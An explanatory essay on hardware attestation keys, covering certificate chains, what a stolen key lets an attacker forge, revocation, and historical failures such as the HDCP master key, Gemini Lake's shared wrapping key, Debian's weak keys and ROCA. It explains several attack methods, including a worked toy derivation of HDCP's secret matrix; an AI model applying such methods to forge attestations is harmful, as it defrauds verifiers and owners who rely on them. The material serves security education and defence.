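# Per-device keys, revocation and recovery after attestation key compromise

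## What does an attestation key prove, and what does a thief gain by copying it?

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. A chip inside the computer uses a secret attestation key to sign a short statement about the computer's hardware and software, called an attestation. The recipient, called the verifier, checks the signature before trusting the computer with anything of value. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give two examples in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of such systems. In one, a bank's server refuses to deal with a machine whose state it cannot confirm. In the other, a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device that wants to run it has passed the check.

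Attestation works only while the key stays inside the chip. Once somebody copies it, a machine with none of the promised protections can sign the same statements. The manufacturer and the verifiers then have to work out which devices they can still trust.

Much of this hardware is used for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a machine in someone else's data centre and the processor encrypts the customer's part of memory so that the data centre's own software cannot read it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on the chip maker AMD's version, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain that the customer needs attestation as well as encryption because an operator could run the work unencrypted while claiming otherwise, or change the code before loading it, and the customer could not tell remotely.

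### Keys, signatures and certificates

Take NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that companies buy by the thousand to train and run AI models. Its attestations rest on pairs of keys. The private key is a large secret number. The public key is a second number, computed from the private one, which anybody may have. Two operations connect them:

- Sign(private key, message) gives a signature.
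- Verify(public key, message, signature) gives true or false.

The second operation gives "true" only if the signature came from exactly that message and the matching private key, and there is no practical way to derive the private key from the public one. So a valid signature proves that something holding the private key signed that exact message. No signature can prove where the key was at the time, or that the key exists only in one particular chip, which is a claim about the hardware and the factory.

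A public key is just a number, so a verifier needs some reason to connect it with a real GPU. A certificate provides that connection through a signed statement that the key belongs to a given device or organisation. The verifier also has to trust whoever signed the certificate, which may require another certificate, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at a root certificate, which the manufacturer signs with its own root key and which the verifier has decided in advance to accept.

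Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced this chain on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA publishes little about the system's internals, so they intercepted the traffic between the driver and the chip and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. Some details remain uncertain, such as which of the GPU's small internal processors does the signing, but they were able to extract the chain's five certificates.

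| Certificate | Public key it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation Certificate | the GPU's attestation key | the GPU, with its Device Identity Key |
| Device Identity Certificate | the GPU's Device Identity Key | NVIDIA's provisioning authority |
| Provisioner Certificate | the provisioning authority's key | NVIDIA's authority for that GPU model |
| Model Certificate | the model authority's key | NVIDIA's root authority |
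| Root Certificate | the root authority's key | NVIDIA's root authority |

NVIDIA burns a different Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses when it makes the chip. The GPU signs attestations with a separate key, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. AMD's server processors do something similar. As Asad and colleagues describe it, the signing key depends on both the chip's fused secrets and its firmware versions, so an update gives the same chip a new key.

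### One attestation from start to finish

The exchange between a verifier and an H100 goes roughly like this.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* sets its length at 32 bytes.
2. The GPU builds a report from the nonce, 64 records of measurements, and information identifying its driver and firmware. It signs the report with the attestation key.
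3. The verifier checks each certificate in the chain up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
4. The verifier asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain, that is, withdrawn it before its expiry date. The possible answers, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists, are "good", "revoked" and "unknown".
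5. The verifier checks the report's signature against the public key in the Attestation Certificate, and checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions, fetches NVIDIA's signed list of expected measurements for those versions, and compares them with the report.

(In NVIDIA's own software the checks on the chain come before the request for the report. The order makes no difference to what the verifier learns.)

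The nonce stops a dishonest operator from saving one good report and sending it again after tampering with the machine. A correct nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent it the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip may have collected the measurements well before then.

The version check catches genuine chips running firmware with a published vulnerability. Their signatures and certificates are valid, so a verifier also sets a minimum firmware version and rejects anything older. The verifier decides how strict to be. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, which covers the equivalent reports from Intel processors, leaves the choice of checks to the verifier.

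An H100 GPU's protected mode works only alongside a processor with its own trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and a careful customer checks an attestation from both the GPU and the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation.

If every check passes, the verifier has learned that a genuine chip, on acceptable firmware, loaded the expected software. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies code but does not show whether the code is any good. A report on the software at launch also does not cover a later break-in.

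### What a copied key allows

Suppose a thief copies the attestation key of one H100. When the verifier sends its nonce, an ordinary computer can now fill in a report with the approved measurements, add the nonce and sign it. The signature is valid, and the certificates are genuine and lead to NVIDIA's root. The status server returns "good" because nobody has reported a theft, and the versions are current. The nonce doesn't help either, because the thief signs a new report for each one. The verifier therefore accepts the ordinary computer as a sound H100, and the computer's owner can read everything the verifier then sends to it.

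In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) copied a key from a machine with an Intel server processor. The machine had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's system can give. Their equipment cost under $1,000, which they considered within reach of hobbyists; earlier work had cited about $170,000 for a similar set-up. The copied key certifies attestation keys, so they could create their own attestation keys, certify them, and sign any report without running a protected environment.

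The researchers' demonstrations with forged attestations give a fair idea of what a thief gains from such a key. BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure that handles millions of dollars a month, relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model front end with no protection. Because they could forge the processor's side of the evidence, they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without copying a key from any GPU.

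In a related attack, WireTap, researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain intended for private contracts, and the network sent them its shared secret seed.

An attestation key can only sign. It does not decrypt other people's memory, and a thief gains nothing from it until somebody trusts a false report and hands over data, a password or a model. Revoking the key afterwards prevents further disclosures but cannot undo those already made.

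How much a thief can forge also depends on which secret leaked. A key that an AMD chip derives for one firmware version lets a thief forge reports for that version only, and it stops being useful once verifiers require a newer one. Losing the seed from which the chip derives all these keys is far worse. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted this seed from AMD's Milan generation using software alone, which made it possible to forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. The number of devices that share the secret also matters. A key common to a whole product line would let a thief pose as any device in it, whereas a key copied from an H100 lets a thief pose only as that GPU.

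Manufacturers do not promise to prevent all of this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's response to the research, still excludes physical attacks of this type from what its protections cover. That is defensible if the verifier trusts the data centre to guard its machines and worries only about its software. It is much harder to defend when the verifier distrusts the party holding the chip. Chuang and colleagues found many blockchain systems in that position, open to anyone who could present a valid attestation from anywhere.

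### Disbelieving a device and stopping it

People use "revocation" for two very different effects. A manufacturer can tell other parties to stop trusting a device, or it can make the device itself stop working.

In most deployed systems, revocation only causes the verifier to reject a device's attestation. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate in a GPU's chain, the verifier's check fails. NVIDIA advises the user to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement, but does not force them to. In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier receives the revocation status, and the user then chooses whether to set the GPU's protected mode to "ready". Outside that mode, the GPU can compute without attestation. Revocation on Intel and AMD processors also works through the verifier.

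So failing attestation hurts only owners who have to convince somebody else. A cloud company whose GPUs fail attestation will lose the customers who check, but an owner who runs its own models on its own GPUs and has nothing to prove to anyone loses nothing.

The thief's computer and the real chip sign with the same key, so a verifier cannot tell their signatures apart. Revoking the key's certificate therefore shuts out both, even if the chip's owner had no part in the theft.

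Stopping a device takes some mechanism inside it that acts without the owner's consent. Birkholz and colleagues describe a simple one, a watchdog timer in a protected part of a computer. The timer forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh confirmation that the system is healthy, so malicious software cannot keep control of the machine. For AI chips, the idea is still a proposal. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss "offline licensing", under which a high-performance chip would operate only while it held a valid licence. This would affect even an owner who doesn't need anyone else's trust, and would give that owner a strong reason to attack the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues think it would have to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

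### Noticing, revoking and restoring

When an attestation key leaks, someone has to notice, revoke the key, and restore trust in the remaining devices. Intel had to attempt all three after TEE.fail.

The compromise was easy to notice because the researchers announced it and even ran a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. A thief who wants to profit will be quieter, and nothing in a forged signature distinguishes it from a legitimate one. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to report it, but this works only if someone has grounds for suspicion.

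In November 2025 Intel revoked the bot's key by adding it to a published list. Only verifiers that had fetched the list since 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November then rejected the bot's reports. Intel warned that the researchers' sample checking tool would keep accepting the forgeries because it contained an older copy of the list.

Restoring trust is usually the slow part. For an ordinary flaw, Intel issues a fix and then changes what attestation reports, so that verifiers can tell updated machines from the rest. Intel calls this TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for an attestation to be reliable. Declaring every unpatched machine out of date at once could cut off a large share of a service's users, so Intel allows grace periods.

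TEE.fail does not fit that process, because there is no fix to install. The attack exploits the way these processors encrypt memory, and Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change this. Revoking one copied key leaves every other processor of the same design open to the same $1,000 attack. Some services now ask for evidence beyond the attestation, either that the machine is in a secure data centre or that its processor is on a list of individual chips whose location somebody has confirmed.

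## Why does one copied shared key defeat every device, and what do per-device keys confine?

A class break is a single successful attack that defeats every device of a kind. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains the idea with door locks. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if both locks are the same model. A flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and anyone who obtains the attacker's software can then do the same without the skill. Schneier compares this to the difference between burglaries, which happen to a few houses a year, and floods, which reach the whole neighbourhood or nobody. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike floods, look for weak spots.

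A thief who copies a shared attestation key from one device can pose as any other device that uses it. The thief can choose which device to attack, so the whole product line is only as safe as its least protected device.

In 2013, Siemens gave its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers, which run factory machinery, a shared built-in private key because it saw no practical way to manage and distribute separate keys in industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek. Siemens' *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022) warned that an attack on a single controller could reveal the key for its entire product family. Siemens rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The key protected configuration data and communications rather than attestations, but a shared attestation key would likewise let an attacker who extracts it from one device compromise every device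 that uses it.

### The cost per device

Let C be the effort needed to extract a key and N the number of devices that hold it. Extracting a shared key defeats all N devices, so the effort per defeated device is C/N, compared with C when each device has its own key.

Suppose extraction costs $50,000 and the manufacturer has sold a million devices. If they share a key, the attacker pays 5 cents per device. If each has its own, the attacker pays $50,000 per device, or $50 billion for all of them, and has no reason to begin unless posing as a single device is worth more than $50,000. (This assumes that nobody can guess one device's key from another's, which depends on how well the factory generates them.)

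The $50 billion figure is too high, though, because it assumes that every extraction costs as much as the first. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a method for rating attacks on smartcards, separates the effort of demonstrating an attack from the effort of repeating it, for instance after someone has published a script. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), a similar method for login software, notes that creating an attack for the first time generally takes most of the resources and skill.

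So it is better to split C into F, the one-off cost of working out the attack, and c, the cost of carrying it out on one device. Defeating k devices with separate keys then costs an average of F/k + c per device. If F is $49,000 and c is $1,000, the first extraction still costs $50,000, but each later one costs only $1,000.

| Devices defeated | Cost per device, shared key | Cost per device, per-device keys |
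|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 | $500 | $1,490 |
| 10,000 | $5 | about $1,005 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.05 | about $1,000 |

With a shared key, the attacker's cost per device falls towards zero as the number of devices grows. With per-device keys, it falls only to c, the cost of repeating the attack, so the protection is worth about c per device. The equipment in the TEE.fail research cost under $1,000 and can be reused on the next server. The main remaining obstacle to attacks of this type is getting access to the machine. WireTap, for example, requires physical access, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but someone who owns a warehouse full of the processors already has access.

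Two proposals for AI chips are meant to raise c. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip, for example by putting important parts of it into logic that the manufacturer can reconfigure, so that an attack on one design would reach only a fraction of all chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead put thousands of small security circuits into each chip, each blocking an essential operation unless it has recently received a licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of them, on every chip, without damaging the surrounding logic. If a circuit has to hold a secret, Petrie wants that secret to be unique to the circuit, so that scanning one does not unlock many. Nobody has yet built either idea into an AI chip and had attackers test it, so how far they would raise c is a guess.

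### One key on many false machines

The calculation so far counts genuine devices whose keys an attacker has copied. The risk to a verifier, however, depends on how many false machines it might accept, and per-device keys don't limit that number. A thief can install a copied key on 5,000 ordinary computers as easily as on one, so a key that cost $50,000 works out to $10 per false machine.

A copied per-device key limits the machines using it to one identity, because they must all present the same device's certificate. A verifier that counts how often each certificate appears might detect that one chip appears to be attesting for thousands of machines. A verifier that checks each attestation on its own won't detect the problem, and neither will 5,000 separate verifiers that each encounter the chip once.

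The damage therefore depends on how long the thief can use the key. If verifiers accept 200 false attestations a day, they will have accepted 18,000 if the manufacturer revokes the key after 90 days, but 600 if it does so after three. Per-device keys let the manufacturer revoke one key without harming other owners, but they do not shorten this time. Somebody still has to notice the theft, identify the stolen key, and tell the verifiers.

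### Revoking a shared key

Even if the manufacturer promptly detects that a shared key has been copied, it has no good remedy. Revoking a copied key shuts out every genuine device that holds it along with the thief, and here a million devices hold it. A verifier must either reject them all or keep accepting forgeries.

The manufacturer also cannot simply send out replacement keys over a network, because it must first verify that each device is genuine. If the shared key was the device's only way to prove that, a thief who has copied it can send a request for a new key that is indistinguishable from a real device's. The manufacturer needs a second secret in the device that the thief has not copied, or it has to get the hardware back.

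Siemens responded by abandoning the global key. From version 17 of its engineering software, with matching controller firmware, a separate password protects each device's configuration data, and communications use TLS, the standard protocol for secure websites. Controllers that have moved to the new scheme are no longer vulnerable to attacks using the old key, but those that have not been updated remain exposed, and Siemens could not have protected them by revoking anything.

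A batch key is a compromise between the two arrangements, and some makers of phones and login tokens choose one to protect their users' privacy. Smaller batches limit the harm from both the theft of a key and its revocation. If the million devices in the earlier example are divided into 100 batches of 10,000, one extraction defeats 10,000 devices at $5 each, and revoking the key cuts off 10,000 owners instead of a million.

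### HDCP: separate keys from one matrix

Giving each device its own key helps only if the keys are independent. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between, say, a disc player and a television, and lets each end check that the other is a licensed device. It looks like a per-device system because every device has its own private key and the licensing authority can put a leaked key on a revocation list.

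However, the authority calculated all those private keys from one secret. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that this made separate keys worthless. A simplified version of the scheme works as follows.

- The authority holds a secret master matrix S, a 40-by-40 grid of 56-bit numbers.
- Each device A has a public key v<sub>A</sub>, a list of 40 digits of which 20 are ones and 20 are zeros.
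- Its private key is u<sub>A</sub> = S·v<sub>A</sub>. In other words, the authority adds up the 20 columns of S that the ones in v<sub>A</sub> pick out, keeping only the last 56 bits of each sum.
- When devices A and B connect, they exchange public keys. A computes u<sub>A</sub>·v<sub>B</sub> (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results) and B computes u<sub>B</sub>·v<sub>A</sub>. If S is symmetric about its diagonal, both get the same number, and they use it as their shared secret.

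The calculation only adds entries of the matrix S, so each known pair of public and private keys gives 40 linear equations in the matrix's 1,600 entries. Forty suitable pairs give 1,600 equations, which is enough to solve for every entry.

A smaller version shows how this works. Take a 3-by-3 matrix, allow any pattern of ones and zeros as a public key, and keep only the last digit of every result. The authority's secret is

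```
2 7 1
7 4 3
1 3 5
```

and it has issued keys to three devices.

| Device | Public key | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 9, 1, 4 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 8, 7, 8 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 7, 1 |

When A and B connect, A computes 1 + 4 = 5. B computes 8 + 7 = 15 and keeps the last digit, which is also 5.

Suppose an attacker has extracted the three private keys but has never seen the matrix. C's private key is its first column. A's key is the sum of the first two columns, so subtracting C's key from it leaves the second column (7, 4, 3). Subtracting the second column from B's key leaves the third (1, 3, 5). The attacker now has the whole secret matrix and can invent a device D with the public key 1, 0, 1 and the private key 3, 0, 6. If D connects to B, D computes 0 + 6 = 6, and B computes 8 + 8 = 16, which also ends in 6. B therefore accepts D, although the authority never made it and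 no revocation list contains it.

In the real system, a set of 40 public keys is suitable if the keys differ enough from one another to determine the matrix for every possible device. Crosby and colleagues generated random sets and found that 40 keys were sufficient about 30% of the time, 44 keys 94% of the time and 50 keys 99.9% of the time. Devices disclose their public keys to anything that connects to them, so an attacker could check that a set was suitable before extracting any private keys. The final calculation takes seconds on a desktop computer.

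This changes the cost per device from C to about 40C/N. If each extraction costs $50,000 and there are a million devices, the attacker pays $2 million in all, or $2 per device. HDCP keys cost far less than $50,000 each. Crosby and colleagues noted that a licensed manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each, so the authority was in effect selling its master secret to every customer.

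Crosby and colleagues also considered whether the authority could fix the design by signing each public key. Signatures would stop an attacker from inventing devices, but the attacker could still compute any existing device's private key from its public key, then eavesdrop on the device or clone it. The design was weak because HDCP's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates and made up their own cryptography to fit. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a sound design would have needed just under 30,000.

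For nine years the attack stayed mostly theoretical. Then, on 14 September 2010, reports appeared that somebody had posted the master key online. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed two days later that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel's spokesman told Fox News that the company had derived working device keys from the published numbers. Nobody seems to have broken into the authority, despite the word "theft" in that headline. Two speakers who go by segher and Wanda said in *The master key*, a talk at the hackers' conference 38th Chaos Communication Congress, that they had derived the matrix themselves from public sources and "a bunch of cheapish hardware". In their version, transmitters take their keys from the rows of the matrix and receivers from the columns, so it need not be symmetric, a complication the simplified account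 leaves out.

Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that, after the leak, anyone who records the opening exchange between two devices can work out their private keys and decrypt the video, and anyone can build an unlicensed device that passes as licensed. Revocation could not stop the makers of such devices, because they can generate a new identity whenever the authority blocks an old one. Intel did not try to recall the installed devices. TechSpot reported Intel as saying that several hundred licensees would keep using the system and that it had legal remedies against anyone who sold a circumvention device. The lasting technical fix was a different protocol, HDCP version 2, but Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) notes that most people's televisions still used version 1 two years after the leak.

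### Gemini Lake: separate keys under one wrapper

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the predecessor of TDX, protects part of a program from the rest of the computer. Each SGX processor has two root secrets in its fuses, and both are different in every chip. The processor's remote attestations depend on the root provisioning key. It uses the root sealing key to encrypt stored data so that only the same chip can read it.

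Fuses are large enough for a well-equipped laboratory to read under an electron microscope, though this destroys the chip. Intel therefore encrypts the two secrets before burning them into the fuses. The key that decrypts them, the Global Wrapping Key, is built into the processor's circuitry, where it is much harder to read. But all chips made from a given mask have the same circuitry, and therefore the same wrapping key.

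In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted both root secrets from one of Intel's Gemini Lake processors. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* noted that Intel had already discontinued these low-cost Celeron and Pentium chips. Three days later, Intel (2024) replied that what he had extracted was encrypted. It said an attacker would first have to break the encryption, and "then it would only apply to the individual system under attack".

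Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, an analysis for a company that builds on such processors, agreed that nobody needed to act. But Lauverjat also identified a weakness: attestation on the affected chips now depended on the secrecy of a key they all shared, because a manufacturer cannot change fuses after burning them.

On 31 March 2026, Ermolov posted that he had also extracted the Global Wrapping Key. Intel's 8 April announcement (2026) described this as the key that decrypts the device-specific SGX key.

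The two announcements are consistent. The 2024 one was right that a decrypted provisioning key exposes only the chip it came from, but it omitted that the same wrapping key protected every chip, so an attacker who obtained it once would have got past the encryption on all of them. In the terms used earlier, Intel described the effort of obtaining the wrapping key as part of c, which an attacker must repeat for each chip, when it belonged in F, which is needed only once.

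Even so, the break is less severe than HDCP's. The wrapping key alone does not let anyone forge an attestation. An attacker still has to extract the encrypted secret from each chip, and doing so for one Gemini Lake processor lets them impersonate only that processor.

Intel says the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked the latest security fixes, and that their manufacturer had not switched on the write protection Intel recommends. According to Intel, the method puts the processor into a debugging state using flaws that Intel has since mitigated, some dating from 2017. It also says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX. In the accompanying advisory, first published for a related flaw, Intel (2022) names the new problem "Use of Default Cryptographic Key", rates its severity as medium, and says the attack is complex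 and requires special internal knowledge. The advisory credits Ermolov with the research.

These points should reassure owners who keep their Gemini Lake computers updated. But an owner who wants to copy the key will choose a badly configured machine and leave it unpatched. Intel does not plan any further mitigations for these products.

In 2024 Lauverjat expected that if attestation on these chips ever failed completely, Intel would revoke the affected processors and verifiers would reject them automatically. Intel has reported only "informational changes" to its attestation service, which now refers to the advisory for the first of the two affected processor versions. Revoking the whole line would make verifiers reject the chips of every honest Gemini Lake owner, most of whom have never lost a key. That might be acceptable for such an old and cheap product, but it would be much harder to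 accept for a current server processor.

Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes the same arrangement as Gemini Lake's in Intel's management engine, a separate small processor inside Intel's chipsets. Each chip has unique secrets in its fuses, but a single Fuse Encryption Key protects them across a whole generation. Positive Technologies said it had extracted that key as well. Intel responded in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that systems with current firmware and the recommended factory settings are not susceptible.

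### Copies outside the chip

If a manufacturer keeps a copy of a chip's secret, a thief may be able to steal that copy instead of attacking the chip. According to older SGX documentation that heise online cites, Intel generates a root provisioning key for each processor, burns it into the fuses, and stores a copy in a protected data centre, in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for holding keys). Intel does not store the root sealing key, and its staff have said the same on the company's support forum.

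Anyone who copied that store would have the attestation secrets of every processor it covers without opening a single chip. The cost per device is again C/N, where C is now the cost of robbing one of the company's best-guarded rooms or bribing someone who works there. C may well be enormous, but the chips' owners cannot inspect the room, and if a theft were discovered, Intel would have to treat every key in the store as compromised.

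A manufacturer can avoid storing devices' private keys by having each chip generate its own key pair and send only the public key to the factory. The manufacturer still needs its own private key to sign the devices' certificates, and a thief with that key could certify devices that do not exist.

Petrie's off-switch for AI chips has both versions of the problem. In the main design, the chip contains only a public key, so it has no secret to extract. The licensing authority holds the matching private key, and anyone who stole it could license every chip indefinitely. Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, and would give different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage. An alternative design uses secrets shared by the chip and the licensing authority to protect against future quantum computers. If each of a million chips had 10,000 circuits,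 each with its own secret, the authority would have to guard ten billion secrets.

Users of attestation can also reintroduce a shared secret that the manufacturer took care to avoid. Secret Network, the blockchain whose test version accepted WireTap's forged attestation, stored the same private key inside the protected environment of every computer that ran the network. Although those computers had separate attestation keys, a thief needed to compromise only one computer to get the network's key. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, an account of an earlier weakness in the same network, warned users that their past transactions might be exposed. Revoking the processor's attestation key would keep that machine from rejoining, but anyone who had already copied the network's key could still read whatever it encrypted.

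## What if every device has its own key but the keys are weak?

HDCP's keys failed because the licensing authority calculated them all from one secret matrix. Per-device keys can also fail by accident if the software that generates them uses too little randomness. The software draws a random number and computes the private and public keys from it. If that number can take only R values, there are only R possible key pairs, however long the keys are. An attacker who knows the software can generate all R pairs in advance and look up the private key for any public key. Protecting the key in hardware doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never needs to touch the chip.

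### Debian's 32,767 keys

A large share of the internet's servers use the software library OpenSSL to make keys. On 13 May 2008, the Linux distribution Debian warned its users that Luciano Bello had found the random numbers in its own version of OpenSSL to be predictable (Weimer, 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*).

The fault dated from 2006, when a Debian developer removed a line of code because a testing tool flagged it for reading memory the program had not yet filled. That line also fed nearly all the real randomness into the generator. Without it, almost the only input that varied between runs was the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program and which by default went no higher than 32,767. Debian could therefore produce only about 32,767 different keys of any one type and length on any one kind of processor, so a 2,048-bit key was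 as easy to guess as a 15-bit number.

Separate machines could also end up with the same key by chance. If process numbers were spread evenly, there would be a 50% chance that two machines in a group of 213 had the same key. In practice, matches were more likely, because computers that make their keys the first time they start tend to do so with similar process numbers.

The small number of keys did make the weak ones easy to reject. Debian generated them all and distributed blacklists of their fingerprints. Its updated login software refused any key on the list, so nobody had to report a theft or work out who owned which key. The list for each type and length of key has 98,301 entries, covering three kinds of processor, and fits in a small file.

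Replacing the keys was much slower. Debian's advisory, as reproduced by Mondoo, told users to recreate every key made with the faulty versions, including keys they had since moved to unaffected systems. Installing the corrected library did not fix existing keys. For *When Private Keys Are Public* (2009), Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 secure web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of those were still using them, and certificate authorities had kept certifying weak keys long after the announcement. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues still found Debian's weak keys on about 53,000 servers that accept remote logins, roughly one in 200.

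Bad randomness can also expose a key that was strong when it was generated. Some signature algorithms, including the elliptic-curve algorithm that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA use for attestation, need a fresh secret number for every signature. Anyone who can guess that number can calculate the private key from the signature. An attestation chip therefore needs good random numbers (or a safe way of deriving these secrets) for as long as it is in use, not only when it generates its key.

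### Keys that share a factor

Heninger and colleagues found another failure that no blacklist would have caught. In RSA, a widely used method for signing and encryption, the public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute the private key. No known computer can factor a well-made N of 2,048 bits.

Many cheap routers and firewalls generated their keys the first time they started, when they had collected very little randomness. Two of them might choose the same prime p and then, after slightly different events, a different prime q. Each public key looks sound by itself, but anyone who compares the two can find p and factor both. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, so they factor into 7 × 11 and 7 × 13. Finding a common divisor is quick even for enormous numbers. By comparing millions of public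 keys, Heninger and colleagues obtained the private keys of 0.5% of the secure web hosts they scanned.

### ROCA: a shortcut in the chip

In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues found a similar weakness in security chips, which people buy to keep keys safe and which are harder to replace than server software. Their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a library from the German chip maker Infineon produced RSA primes with far too little randomness. The flaw became known as ROCA.

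Finding a large prime means testing many candidates, which is slow on a small chip. Infineon's library saved time by building candidates that no small prime could divide. Each had the form

p = k·M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

where M is the product of several dozen of the smallest primes, and only k and a vary. ("x mod M" is the remainder when M divides x.) Much of each prime was therefore predictable.

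The same pattern made the keys recognisable. One of the primes in M is 37, and dividing a power of 65537 by 37 always leaves a remainder of 1, 10 or 26. Multiplying any two of those remainders and dividing by 37 also leaves 1, 10 or 26. The public number N = p·q therefore always leaves one of these three remainders, whereas an ordinary RSA key can leave any of 36. About one ordinary key in 12 passes this test by chance, and about one in five passes the equivalent test with 11, but almost none pass the tests for a few dozen small primes combined. Nemec and colleagues report that the check takes microseconds on a laptop.

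Finding the private key takes far longer. The costs below are theirs, except for the last column, which assumes one processor core costs five cents an hour.

| Length of flawed key | Worst case | Expected | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | under 3 CPU-months | under 1.5 CPU-months | about $55 |
| 2,048 bits | under 100 CPU-years | under 50 CPU-years | about $22,000 |

The cost of repeating the attack on another device, c, is almost nothing for Debian keys but about $22,000 for a 2,048-bit ROCA key. That may be enough to protect an ordinary person's login but not a key that signs software for millions of computers. The ROCA attack also splits easily across many machines, so an attacker with enough money would not have to wait 50 years.

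Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, login tokens and trusted platform modules (TPMs), the security chips that hold keys and sign attestations for many PCs. Computer makers could update TPM firmware, but the owner then had to clear the chip and create new keys. Yubico could not change the firmware of the YubiKey 4 tokens it had already sold, so it offered customers replacements.

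### Estonia renews its identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services and banks and to sign documents with legal force. The researchers told the government about the flaw at the end of August 2017, and it told the public on 5 September. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives the number of flawed cards as 800,000. In theory, an attacker who calculated a card's private key could impersonate its holder and sign or decrypt documents.

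At first the government left the cards working. The e-Governance Academy's *How to manage massive but theoretical ID-card security risk?* recounts that officials thought the danger was still theoretical. Public services stayed open, and online voting in October's local elections went ahead. The police closed the public database of the cards' public keys, because an attacker needs the public key to begin. This only partly reduced the risk, since anyone who had received a signed document from a cardholder already had that person's public key.

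Cardholders could begin renewing their cards from home in late October. The researchers presented their full method at a conference around the end of the month, and at midnight on 3 November the government suspended the certificates of every flawed card that had not yet been renewed. EDRi, a European digital rights group, cites a police notice of 13 November that the cards now worked only with new certificates. Holders could renew online or at a police office until the end of March 2018, even if their certificates had been suspended.

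During a renewal, the card received new software, generated a new pair of keys and got new certificates for them. The new keys used elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics from RSA, so the card did not use Infineon's faulty prime search to make them. Estonia could do this because the cards' chips already supported elliptic curves and a system for updating them over the internet already existed. Without both, it would have had to manufacture and hand out 800,000 new cards.

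*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, says the team settled on this plan quickly, mainly because there was no alternative. Most of the work went into writing and testing the new card software, adapting the update system, and getting the banks, agencies and other services to accept elliptic-curve keys. A card with a sound new key is useless if the bank's computer cannot check its signatures, and the same would be true of an attestation key and its verifiers.

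Old signatures remained valid because Estonian law had always required a time stamp on them, so a court could see that somebody had signed a contract before the flaw became known. An attestation doesn't need this protection because the verifier checks it once, within seconds.

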